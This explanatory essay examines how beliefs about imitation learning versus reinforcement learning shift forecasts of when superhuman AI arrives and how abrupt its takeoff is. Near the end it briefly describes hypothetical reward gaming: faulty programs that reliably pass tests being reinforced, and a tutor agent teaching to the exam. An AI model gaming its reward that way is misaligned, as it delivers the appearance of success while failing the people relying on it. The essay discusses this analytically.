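# How the imitation-versus-experience question changes AI timeline and takeoff forecasts

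## Imitation, experience and the two things a forecast predicts

AI forecasters estimate when artificial intelligence will reach given levels of ability and how quickly it will improve from there. Today's leading AI systems are large language models, programs that produce text and computer code one small piece at a time. They learn partly by imitation, which means predicting what humans have written, and partly from experience, which means trying things and receiving a score. Researchers disagree about how far each kind of learning can go, and much of the disagreement among forecasters comes down to this question. A forecaster's answer changes both the expected date of very capable AI and how sudden its arrival would be, but an answer that makes the date later need not make the arrival more gradual.

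### Two ways to learn a proof

Pretraining is the first stage of training. Developers take a very large body of mostly human text, cut it into tokens (words or fragments of words) and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. At every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training procedure computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that really came next, and then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to make the penalty slightly smaller. Over a text of tokens x₁ to x_T the total penalty is

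loss = − Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The textbook proof that the square root of 2 is irrational supposes that √2 = p/q in lowest terms, squares both sides to get p² = 2q², and concludes that p² is "even". If the model gives the word "even" a probability of 0.4 at that point, the penalty is 0.92. An update that raises the probability to 0.5 cuts the penalty to 0.69. After enough textbooks, the model can write out the whole proof, and probably the matching one for √3. Nothing in the procedure checks the mathematics, so if most of the textbooks contained the same error, the model would learn it.

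Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which a system tries actions and the training procedure makes the rewarded ones more likely. For example, the model might make 64 attempts to prove the same theorem, this time in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check every step of a proof. If the checker accepts only one attempt, that attempt gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the steps of the successful attempt more probable. That proof may be one that no human has written, and it may look nothing like the one in the textbook. A reward that a program can compute reliably, like this one, is called a verifiable reward. Test suites for computer code also provide verifiable rewards.

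Pretraining and RL update a model in similar ways. In the simplest form of RL, each update multiplies the reward by the gradient of the log-probability of a piece of text, the same gradient that pretraining uses. With rewards of 0 and 1, this amounts to pretraining on the model's own successes. The difference is that pretraining uses text that people wrote, while RL uses text that the model wrote and a checker selected.

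This also shows why RL needs a decent starting point. If a model succeeds on average once in 64 tries, a little under two thirds of batches of 64 tries will contain at least one success. If it succeeds once in 10,000 tries, fewer than one batch in a hundred will, and a batch with no successes gives the procedure nothing to reinforce. Pretraining gets the model to the point where some of its attempts work.

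Frontier models, the most capable of their time, go through both stages. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, describe pretraining runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, followed by a "post-training" stage that combines several methods. One is further imitation, using examples chosen for a particular field. Another is RL from human feedback, in which the model earns reward for answers that people prefer. This is a mixed case because the model makes its own attempts but people judge them, so it cannot easily reward an answer whose merit no rater can see. A third is RL with verifiable rewards, which developers use for mathematics and code. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, though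 larger pretraining runs have also continued to help.

The dispute is about what will limit progress first, not whether to use imitation or experience, and there are four main answers. The first is human data, on the view that a model trained mostly on what people have written slows down near the level of the people who wrote it. The second is the supply of good rewards, which agents that learn mainly from experience depend on. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect such agents to become superhuman. The third is the learning algorithm, which some think must be replaced by something quite different. The fourth is research effort, which AI systems trained by present methods may soon supply for themselves.

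### Date and speed

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. The milestone has to be explicit because people who compare their timelines are often timing different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several: the development of a system with particular capabilities, an effect in the physical world, AI taking over AI research, and the point after which human decisions no longer matter. Definitions alone can move a date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

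Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Its speed is a separate forecast that also has rival definitions, which Sarma and colleagues compare. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures clock time from human-level AI to superintelligence. He calls minutes to days fast, months to years moderate, and decades or more slow. The AI researcher Paul Christiano measures economic output, and calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The two measures diverge when AI improves rapidly inside a laboratory before it affects the wider economy. Clock time is the more useful measure here because the question is how systems learn.

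For exact milestones, many forecasters borrow from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines its Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) as a system good enough that a company would rather rely on automated AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a stricter definition that includes "research taste", meaning skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. If deployed at a leading AI company today, a SAR would have to match the taste of a research staff in which everyone was as good as the company's best researcher, using 1% of the company's computing power. It would also have to do all of the company's coding using another 5%.

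Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Under the model's test, a system qualifies if it could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It need not do all these jobs at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them using half of the country's AI-relevant computing power.

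Both milestones concern what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, but they differ in breadth. A SAR has to master one field, AI research, where rewards are fairly good because a researcher can train a model and measure whether it improved. TED-AI covers law, management, design and much else where no program can score the work. Someone who thinks that AI learns well only where rewards are good could therefore expect a SAR soon and TED-AI much later, unless the automated researchers find a way around the missing rewards. Mowshowitz thinks the gap would be short, because a SAR can be used to build better AI.

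Current forecasts differ on both date and speed. Lifland and colleagues now think a SAR will probably arrive during 2027, and give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz gives somewhat below even odds of a SAR in 2027. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects a slightly later date but much the same speed. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) predicts AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, then so much progress in a single year that AI equals the best experts in every field by 2030. The researcher Ege Erdil expects much slower progress. In a debate published in late November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040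 for full automation.

### Why the two answers can move apart

Date and speed together give four combinations. Altman used the same two-by-two grid in his 2023 essay for OpenAI, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, and reported that many at the company thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest combination. The four views about learning fit into the grid roughly as follows.

| | Gradual takeoff (several years or more) | Abrupt takeoff (about a year or less) |
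|---|---|---|
| Early (TED-AI by the end of 2030) | No view in its usual form. The "AI research first" view lands here if each advance costs much more research than the last. | AI research first: present methods automate AI research, and years of progress fit into one.<br><br>Experience: trial and reward carry AI far past human skill, though only in fields with good rewards. |
| Late (TED-AI after 2030) | Human-data cap: progress slows near the level of the people who produced the data. | New method: language models stall, and a different kind of learning later overtakes them suddenly. |

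The human-data cap belongs in the late row of the table because TED-AI is by definition more capable than nearly all of the people whose work the model imitates. For a lower milestone, such as matching an ordinary professional, the same view would belong in the early row. "Abrupt" in the table refers only to clock time. Capabilities can rise quickly and still pass through every intermediate level, which is why Sarma and colleagues say that even a forecast as aggressive as *AI 2027* may be consistent with a gradual takeoff in Christiano's sense.

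If strong evidence appeared that imitation stalls near human level and that RL on top of it does not help much, the forecast date for artificial general intelligence would move later. According to Sarma and colleagues, people who think present architectures suffice tend to expect it in the late 2020s or early 2030s, while those who think deep learning has fundamental limits say the 2050s or later, which gives a sense of the size of the shift.

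The effect on takeoff speed is less obvious. Chips would keep accumulating while methods stood still, and whoever found a better method could run it on all of them at once. Forecasters call this accumulated hardware a compute overhang. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, also expects a sharp takeoff, from a new kind of learning "probably 5–25 years" away, but mainly because the new method would need so little computation and further research. On either account, limits on language models would make the date later and the takeoff sharper.

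It could also make both slower. One commenter on Byrnes's post objected that if language models fizzle, there is no compelling reason to expect a much better replacement within five or ten years, since neuroscience is an old field and has not found the brain's core algorithm. Another replied that computing has only recently become cheap enough for many experiments at the scale of a human lifetime's learning, so neuroscience's long failure is weaker evidence than it looks. That commenter still thought this point alone should not raise anyone's probability above about 25% for the next ten years.

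Conversely, evidence that present training keeps working brings the forecast date forward. Altman's essay argues that an earlier date probably also means a slower takeoff, because there is less overhang. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes the same link, but grants that a slow takeoff after a long wait would be even safer if we could count on it.

In the AI Futures Project's simulations, by contrast, early arrival and fast takeoff go together because some of the same parameters drive both. The simulations track how long each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes compared with the previous one, counting only improvements in research taste. The doublings shorten at least as steeply as in the group's earlier *AI 2027* model in 17% of all runs, and in 35% of the runs that reach superhuman coding in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's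 forecasters, was not convinced, and suspected that a late takeoff might be extremely fast because of the hardware accumulated by then.

These two claims are probably compatible. The simulations vary how strongly research responds to automation along one path of development, while the overhang argument compares that path succeeding with it failing and being replaced by another. Earlier timelines may well mean faster takeoff if the original path succeeds, but takeoff could be both later and more sudden if another path replaces it.

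### Averaging over the hypotheses

Few forecasters are certain which view is right, so an overall forecast has to combine them. The rule is a weighted average:

P(milestone by year t) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) × P(milestone by t | Hᵢ)

Each Hᵢ is a hypothesis about what limits progress, P(Hᵢ) is the forecaster's confidence in it, and the last term is the chance of reaching the milestone by year t if Hᵢ is true. A forecaster who thinks language models may have to be replaced therefore needs to give a range of dates for that case too.

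The hypotheses must exclude one another, and their weights must add up to one. The four views as people usually state them do not meet these conditions, since experience could, for instance, both produce superhuman skill in mathematics and automate AI research. A forecaster therefore has to draw the boundaries first and leave some weight for possibilities that nobody has described. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues also assumes no deliberate slowdown, so anyone who thinks a slowdown likely needs to add that case before comparing the forecast with an unconditional date.

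If one hypothesis puts the milestone in 2027 or 2028 and another puts it around 2045, the median of their averaged forecasts may fall in the mid-2030s, a period that neither hypothesis favours. Reporting only the median would hide this disagreement.

The same sum works for takeoff, with "the takeoff is abrupt" in place of "milestone by t". The weights also change as time passes. If year t arrives without the milestone, each hypothesis should be reweighted:

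P(Hᵢ | no milestone by t) = P(Hᵢ) × [1 − P(milestone by t | Hᵢ)] ÷ [1 − P(milestone by t)]

A delay shifts weight from hypotheses that predicted an early date to the others. If most of that weight goes to the human-data cap, the delay is evidence for a gradual takeoff. If most of it goes to the new-method view, the forecaster should expect a later date and less warning when it comes.

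## The view that human data slows progress near human level

The case for the human-data cap depends on the claim that AI can more easily reach abilities that humans already have and have recorded (catch-up) than go beyond what any human has done or recorded (frontier expansion).

### Why the frontier costs more

Models can catch up to human knowledge relatively easily because people have already made the discoveries. Mathematicians took well over a century to put calculus on firm foundations, and a model can learn the result from textbooks that leave out nearly all of the failed attempts. To go beyond the best human work, a system has no textbooks to learn from, so it has to come up with candidate ideas, most of them wrong, and find out which ones work. If spending stays the same, progress should therefore slow once the model has absorbed what people know.

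Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) makes the argument in terms of data quality. Developers now improve training data mostly by drawing on existing skill. They filter out poor web pages, pay experts to record their work and turn real software into practice tasks. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Forethought calls the best data developers can easily get this way the "human-quality ceiling". To go above it, AI has to construct the data itself, for instance by thinking about each problem for a long time and then training on the improved answers. Forethought expects this to work, but expects each gain to take more resources.

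*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes a case that gives some idea of how much computation a discovery can take. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, with a smooth force acting on the fluid, can develop a singularity in finite time. The proof took roughly 10,000 AI agents 88 hours and about 130 billion output tokens. Later models can learn the proof by reading it. A famous open problem is an extreme case, but the argument depends on this difference in computation between finding a proof and reading one.

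Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue for a stronger conclusion in *From AGI to ASI*, using a thought experiment about a modern model trained on as many tokens as today's, but with only the science that people had before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. That seems right, but no person living before Newton could have done it either. Humanity got there over several centuries, through many intermediate ideas and measurements. The thought experiment supports the claim that expanding the frontier of knowledge is slow and takes a lot of resources, but it does not settle whether a model could take the next single step.

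### A cap, a lasting slowdown and a temporary one

People who accept this difference in cost can still disagree about what happens to progress near human level. It could stop there, slow permanently, or slow for a time and then recover as spending catches up with the higher cost.

How much progress slows depends on the numbers. Suppose, as an invented example, that human data contain 100 units of skill that cost a developer 1 each, and that every further unit costs 10. The developer's budget starts at 10 and doubles every year. In the first three years the developer gains 10, 20 and 40 units, for a total of 70. In the fourth year the budget is 80, which buys the remaining 30 units of human skill and 5 units beyond it, for a gain of 35. The next three budgets buy 16, 32 and 64 units. Progress slows but doesn't plateau, and by the seventh year the annual gain is larger than in any year before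 the human data ran out.

Changing the later cost or the growth of the budget gives very different results:

| Cost of each unit beyond 100 | Budget | Gains in years 1 to 7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, as before | Doubles yearly | 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320, 640 | 1,270 |
| 10 | Doubles yearly | 10, 20, 40, 35, 16, 32, 64 | 217 |
| 10 | Doubles, then quadruples yearly from year 5 | 10, 20, 40, 35, 32, 128, 512 | 777 |
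| Starts at 10 and doubles over every further 20 units | Doubles yearly | 10, 20, 40, 35, 11, 14, 17 | 147 |
| Infinite | Doubles yearly | 10, 20, 40, 30, 0, 0, 0 | 100 |

An infinite cost produces the hard cap, which no budget can overcome. A cost that keeps rising produces the lasting slowdown. In that row, the annual gain rises towards 20 units but never passes it, even though the budget doubles every year. If the cost stays at 10 and AI makes the budget grow faster, the dip nearly disappears.

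That last possibility is close to what one LessWrong commenter expected, in response to a post called *Why I am not an AI extinction cautionista*. The post had suggested there might be a hard cap at roughly the top 0.1% of human intelligence. Going past it might need some undiscovered "secret sauce", without which machine learning would go on emulating humans and discover nothing new. The commenter thought it more likely that passing the top human level would just take more expensive data than reaching it. Human data gives models a head start, the commenter argued, so we should expect progress to be rapid up to that level and harder beyond it. The commenter still expected little overall delay, because AI would speed up the growth of data and computing power at roughly the same time. If AI becomes useful enough to enlarge the budget only some years after the cheap data has run out, the slowdown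 lasts longer.

Forethought also expects a temporary slowdown, but for a different reason. Losing the human source of data makes every later step harder by roughly the same factor. If each step would otherwise have been shorter than the one before, it still will be when every step takes, say, 50% longer. This holds if the difficulty jumps once and then stays constant, as in the rows with a cost of 10, but not if it keeps rising.

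Some evidence suggests that further progress takes increasing amounts of work. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They reply that 18 times as many artificial researchers would be fairly easy to supply. They estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, so the increase would take little more than a year. Artificial researchers would still have to wait for their experiments. Sunehag adds that progress can accelerate in calendar time even while each comparable improvement takes more total work, provided that resources grow faster than the difficulty.

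*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an essay on the blog beren.io, gives a more practical reason to expect a lasting slowdown. Developers now obtain many new abilities by paying experts to demonstrate them and by building practice tasks one at a time. Covering all human skills this way would be extremely expensive and slow. The author thinks it is unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence, and has moved slightly towards longer timelines as a result. The concern is serious because developers have to pay again for each new skill, but it depends on models continuing to need so many examples.

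A cap may also apply to only some skills. Byrnes's *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* discusses the view that language models will level off before they transform the world. In a June 2026 update, Byrnes regretted the word "plateau". Chess engines keep getting better at chess, but they would level off at 50% on a test made up half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia. Language models might likewise keep improving at many things while staying bad at a few important ones.

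### How much human text is left

Running out of human text is different from reaching human level. A model could train on all the available text and still be worse than experts in trades that few people write about. It could also reach the level of the best writers in a field long before it has used all the available text.

The standard estimate of how much public human text is worth training on comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put it at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected, with 80% confidence, that models would use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. An earlier version, from 2022, had predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. The date moved because carefully filtered web pages turned out to be at least as useful as books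 and papers, which made the estimated stock five times larger, and because models could train on the same text several times without much harm, which added another factor of two to five.

The date also depends on how developers divide their computing power between model size and amount of text. Villalobos and colleagues expected the text to last until 2028 if developers used the best balance for a fixed training budget. Many developers prefer to "overtrain", or train a smaller model on more text, because small models are cheaper to run. Overtraining by a factor of 5 would use up the stock of text by 2027, and overtraining by a factor of 100 would do so by 2025.

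December 2026 falls inside the forecast window, and the heavier rate of data use may be the relevant one. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which Patel's site published in September 2026, estimates that frontier models are overtrained by up to 100 times. The supply of text is growing too slowly to help much. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), web data grows by about 3% a year, while the compute developers use for pretraining quadruples. At those rates, five years would bring 16% more text and about a thousand times more compute.

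AI progress has continued anyway, largely because developers found other things to train on. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and its GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains therefore came from post-training and RL. One participant in a LessWrong discussion, *We run out of data in 2028-2031*, concluded that in some sense the data had run out a while ago, and that progress had continued because developers were making more data.

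Researchers have also found ways to get more out of the text they have. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, each limited to 10 billion tokens of original text and a training budget of 40 billion tokens. One model was trained on the text four times. The other was trained on it once, with added reasoning that a language model had written about each document. They performed similarly at first, but as the fresh text ran out, the first model levelled off or improved slowly, while the second kept improving, especially at mathematics. *Pre-training under infinite compute* limited its models to 200 million tokens and estimated that a better recipe, which included combining several models, could match the standard recipe's best possible performance with about a fifth of the data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that training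 on repeated, paraphrased or distilled text lowers a model's prediction error, but that the benefit of extra compute shrinks as models grow.

The experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* gives the best reason to keep worrying about data supply. It paired model designs with public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025 and compared the results on easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models by a factor of 3.7. Most of the later collections were selected from the same web crawl, and selection can improve a fixed collection only so far. If synthetic data add little, the main source of pretraining gains will stall. The models in the experiment were very small, though, and large ones may depend less on careful selection.

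The shortage of text looks like weak evidence for a cap on AI progress. It limits how far developers can get by training on more human text, but they moved to another method before the shortage stopped them. However, repeating and paraphrasing text mostly helps models learn more of what people already know. This makes it easier for models to catch up with human knowledge, but extending that knowledge is still harder.

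### Can a predictor outgrow its sources?

The best-known reply to the hard cap is that imitating people can require more than human ability. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, asks whether predicting the next word of every text on the internet takes only as much intelligence as the smartest author has. One example is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves. A writer can produce the line "8051, 83, 97" by multiplying 83 by 97, but a predictor that has seen only 8051 has to factor it, which is harder. If the primes are several hundred digits long, a computer can still multiply them easily, but there is no known practical method for factoring the product on an ordinary computer.

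The same thing happens in less artificial text, such as scientific papers. A scientist runs an experiment and writes down the result, while a model predicting the text has to work out the result from the description of the method. Training therefore keeps rewarding better prediction after the model has passed the scientist's ability.

In the discussion under *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, Yudkowsky explained that he was arguing against the claim that training on human text cannot make AI any smarter than the text. Several critics agreed that this claim is false but doubted that refuting it mattered much in practice. One saw no reason to think that models of realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of data, would ever predict well enough to become smarter than the text. The same critic added that text no human source would produce counts as a prediction error, so a model could become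 superhuman at prediction and still write like the people it learned from. Another LessWrong commenter noted that GPT-4 already beat humans at predicting the next token without having all of human intelligence.

The reply refutes the idea of a hard cap in principle, but it leaves open how much extra skill pretraining produces, and whether a model would show that skill without further training that rewards good answers over typical ones.

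A second reply is that the people who produced the data are more capable collectively than any one of them is. One specialist may know that a drug blocks a certain protein, and another may know that the protein drives a disease, while nobody has read both literatures. A single model can learn both facts and connect them. It can also average out individual mistakes. Suppose that for every type of case, 70% of doctors' notes give the right diagnosis and the rest contain scattered errors. A model that learns these frequencies and always picks the most common diagnosis for each type of case will be right every time, outperforming the typical doctor in its data. But if most of the doctors share a mistake, the model will copy it.

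Combining knowledge in this way raises the ceiling but doesn't remove it. In the worked example, it makes the stock of easily learned knowledge larger than 100 units, and doubling the stock to 200 would delay the dip by one year. Genewein and colleagues accept that current models are very good at absorbing and recombining human concepts. They leave open whether such models can form new concepts, and call this possible limit an "abstraction barrier".

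### Dates and takeoff under each version

The hard cap is the most difficult version to defend in December 2026, because AI systems have proved theorems that no human had proved. Those systems learned from RL as well as from human text, so the results do not show what imitation could do alone. But forecasters need to predict the systems that companies build, and Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training have started to match and overtake pretraining as the largest use of compute.

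If a hard cap nevertheless held across most skills, its effect would depend on its level. A cap near the typical author would rule out both a Superhuman AI Researcher and TED-AI until someone found another way to train. Even then, Byrnes does not think we could count on many decades of delay, since researchers could invent and scale up new techniques in 10 or 20 years. A cap near the best author in each field would be less restrictive, because companies could run many copies of an excellent researcher at high speed. Genewein and colleagues think groups of such systems could go far beyond human level even if no single one did. The pace of takeoff would then depend on the supply of chips and how well people organised the copies, and takeoff would probably be gradual unless someone found a new method.

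A lasting slowdown delays ambitious milestones much more than modest ones. In the worked example with steadily rising costs, the developer reaches 120 units in year 6 and 200 units in year 10. If costs had never risen, it would have reached them in years 4 and 5. The takeoff is gradual because each year adds about the same amount of skill. A budget that quadrupled every year would raise the limit on yearly progress from 20 units to 40, but progress would accelerate only while the budget's growth rate kept rising.

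With a temporary slowdown the delay has a simple upper bound. If skill beyond the ceiling costs k times as much as skill below it, and the budget grows by a factor of g each year, then

delay ≤ log k ÷ log g years

If ten times as much compute is needed and the compute budget doubles every year, the bound is 3.3 years. It falls to 1.7 years if the budget grows fourfold a year, the recent rate for pretraining compute. With the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate for effective compute, it is one year. Needing a hundred times as much compute would double these figures. The takeoff would begin more slowly but could still become abrupt later. Forethought would be surprised if such effects made an intelligence explosion take more than twice as long, and notes that they may be small because data in many areas are already close to the human-quality ceiling.

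A forecaster who sees progress slow near human level should therefore be careful about moving the date much later. In year 5 of the example, the annual gain has fallen to 16 units if the slowdown is temporary and to 11 if it is lasting, and the two cases would be hard to tell apart in practice. By year 7, the annual gain is 64 units if the slowdown was temporary and 17 if it is lasting.

The cost ratio k probably varies a lot between fields. Leela Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, is superhuman with only about 50 million parameters, far fewer than a large language model has. It could easily generate new games, and the rules determined who won, so it needed no expensive expert data to surpass the best human players. By contrast, a company that wants better-than-human management decisions may have to wait years to learn whether each one was right.

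## The view that experience brings abrupt superhuman skill where rewards are good

David Silver and Richard Sutton expect AI to become superhuman by learning from the results of its own actions. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and Sutton is a founder of modern reinforcement learning. Their forecast implies that progress will be fastest where good feedback is easy to get, as it is in Go but not in management.

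### The case for an "era of experience"

Silver and Sutton accept that imitation can make a system competent at a great many tasks, but think it probably cannot make one superhuman across many important ones. They wrote in April 2025 that in mathematics, coding and science, developers had already used most of the data that could improve a strong system, or soon would. For example, a model that can already prove hard theorems would learn little from a million more beginners' proofs. New theorems and inventions are also missing from human data by definition.

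They also doubt that a fixed recipe for synthetic data could fill the gap, because a better model would soon outgrow it. Data from an agent's own attempts, however, improves as the agent does. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

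They propose agents that would keep learning over months or years, whereas a chatbot carries little or nothing from one conversation to the next. Unlike chatbots, the agents would also act on the world directly, for instance by running code or operating a telescope, and would plan by predicting the effects of their actions. They might reason in some form more efficient than human language.

The most important point for a forecast is that the agent's rewards would come from the results of its actions. Usually, an expert instead rates how good an answer looks, which Silver and Sutton call "prejudgement". In their example, an expert who judges a cake recipe and a person who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty both give human feedback, but only the second person's feedback is based on a result.

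Silver and Sutton predict that data from experience will eventually dwarf human data and that agents will surpass every human in many domains. They give no date but call the transition imminent and say today's technology is a sufficient foundation if developers choose the right algorithms.

### How a program can outgrow its teacher

AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, shows how this can work. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the program the rules of Go but no human games. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The network's weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

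Before each move, the program searches ahead by running 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position, favouring moves the network rates highly or that have led to good positions so far, until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search updates the average evaluation of each move that led there. The search returns more often to moves whose averages stay high. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.

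Suppose the network gives a certain move a probability of 10%, but the search visits it in 1,000 of the 1,600 simulations. The search has in effect revised 10% to 62.5%. Training then moves the network towards the search's figure and towards a better prediction of the winner, by reducing

loss = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (+1 or −1), v is the network's prediction of it, πₐ is the search's probability for move a, and pₐ is the network's. The last term keeps the weights θ from growing too large. The improved network gives the next search better initial guesses, so the search finds stronger moves, which become the next targets.

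The middle term is the same kind of penalty that pretraining uses. AlphaGo Zero therefore learns by imitation too, but it imitates its own search, which plays better than the network alone. The final network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it, and a gap of only 200 points means the stronger player wins about 75% of games. The search improves whenever the network does, unlike a human teacher, whose level stays fixed. Improvement can still stop, either because the network is too small to absorb more or because the search no longer finds better moves, but neither limit depends on human ability.

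AlphaGo Zero needed 36 hours of training to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. That network played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours.

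A more general program, AlphaZero, applied almost the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after 4 hours of training, the leading shogi program after less than 2, and the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee after 8. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew the rest. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong. DeepMind still trained a separate copy for each game, so no single trained program was general.

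AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips to generate its games, so its few hours of training contained an enormous amount of play. The research behind it also took decades. The same paper describes earlier chess programs that learned by related methods: NeuroChess, from 1995, won 13% of its games against an ordinary chess program, and Giraffe, from 2015, played about as well as an international master. Learned chess programs had therefore been improving for more than twenty years before AlphaZero went from random to superhuman play in an afternoon. The experience view predicts abrupt progress like that of AlphaZero's training run, once researchers have a working method, a good reward and enough computing power.

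### Three factors that set the speed

How quickly a system can learn from experience in a field depends on how reliable the reward is, how many resources each attempt uses and how long the result takes.

A reward's reliability matters most when success is rare. Suppose that half of a model's programs are correct, and that a test rewards all of these and 5% of the faulty ones. About 95% of the rewarded programs are then correct. On a harder task where only 1% of the programs are correct, the same test would leave only about one in six rewarded programs correct. More attempts will average out random errors in the test, but if one kind of faulty program reliably passes, training will make that kind more common. A reward that was good enough to bring a model up to human level may therefore be too unreliable to take it further.

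The other two factors determine how many attempts a system can learn from. In the table below, the chess figures follow from AlphaZero's 44 million training games in 9 hours, assuming each chip played one game at a time. The other figures are round assumptions, chosen to favor clinical trials.

| | Chess game | Software task | Clinical trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| How good the reward is | Exact, because the rules decide | Good, but tests miss some faults | Measures real outcomes, with noise |
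| Time until the result | About 4 seconds | 1 hour | 3 years |
| Attempts running at once | 5,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Results per day | About 117 million | 240,000 | About 1 |
| Rounds of learning per year, each using the last one's results | About 8 million | 8,760 | One third |

AlphaZero needed roughly 20 million games to overtake Stockfish. At the rates in the table, 20 million software attempts would take about 12 weeks, and 20 million clinical trials would take more than 50,000 years. A system that already knows a lot of medicine would need far fewer attempts than one that starts from random moves, but the reduction would have to be enormous for it to learn drug development mainly from completed trials.

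More money only partly solves this problem. A company could run ten times as many software tasks at once by renting more computers. Running ten times as many clinical trials would produce more results after three years, but nobody could use those results to design the next trials any sooner. AlphaZero could also lose millions of games while it learned without harming anyone, but no regulator would allow an agent to explore by giving patients thousands of bad drugs.

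Takeoff should therefore be staggered. Games came first, and formal mathematics and programming should follow quickly because a computer can check the work. AI's recent proofs of new theorems fit this order. Engineering fields with good simulators should come next, then laboratory science, and finally fields such as management and public policy, where results take years and people disagree about what counts as success. Overall progress could look gradual even if progress within each field was abrupt. For example, if AI went from ordinary to superhuman skill within a year in each of ten equally important fields, with a new field starting every two years, its average skill across them would rise fairly steadily for nearly two decades.

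A Superhuman AI Researcher could therefore come early, while TED-AI would have to wait for progress in the slow fields unless skill carries over from the fast ones. Silver and Sutton give a reason to expect some carryover. Even a simple goal in a complicated environment can require many different skills, so pursuing a single reward well enough might produce broad intelligence. An agent rewarded for a company's profits, for example, would have to learn about customers, law and logistics. AlphaZero isn't evidence for or against this, because chess doesn't require such varied skills.

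### Fields without rules or quick results

Critics of the view often object that board games are unlike most of what people want AI to do. AlphaZero had perfect knowledge of the rules, and its search used them to work out the position after each move, recognise the end of a game and score it. A company deciding whether to launch a product has no such rules. Silver and Sutton concede that game-playing agents never moved from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended ones.

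They reply that the world is full of measurable results, such as profits, error rates, exam scores and energy use. A separate neural network could combine these into a reward for whatever the user wants. If the user asks for help getting fitter, the reward might be based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user would then report whether they were satisfied, and the network would use those reports to correct the reward over time. A small amount of human data could therefore guide a lot of autonomous learning.

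The reply addresses the supply of rewards better than their reliability. A Spanish tutor rewarded for exam results might learn to teach to the exam and neglect conversation. Feedback from the pupil would help if the pupil noticed, but someone who has never spoken with a native speaker may stay satisfied for a long time. The proposal looks promising for short tasks with visible results, but it leaves the agent dependent on human judgement when giving advice whose faults appear only years later.

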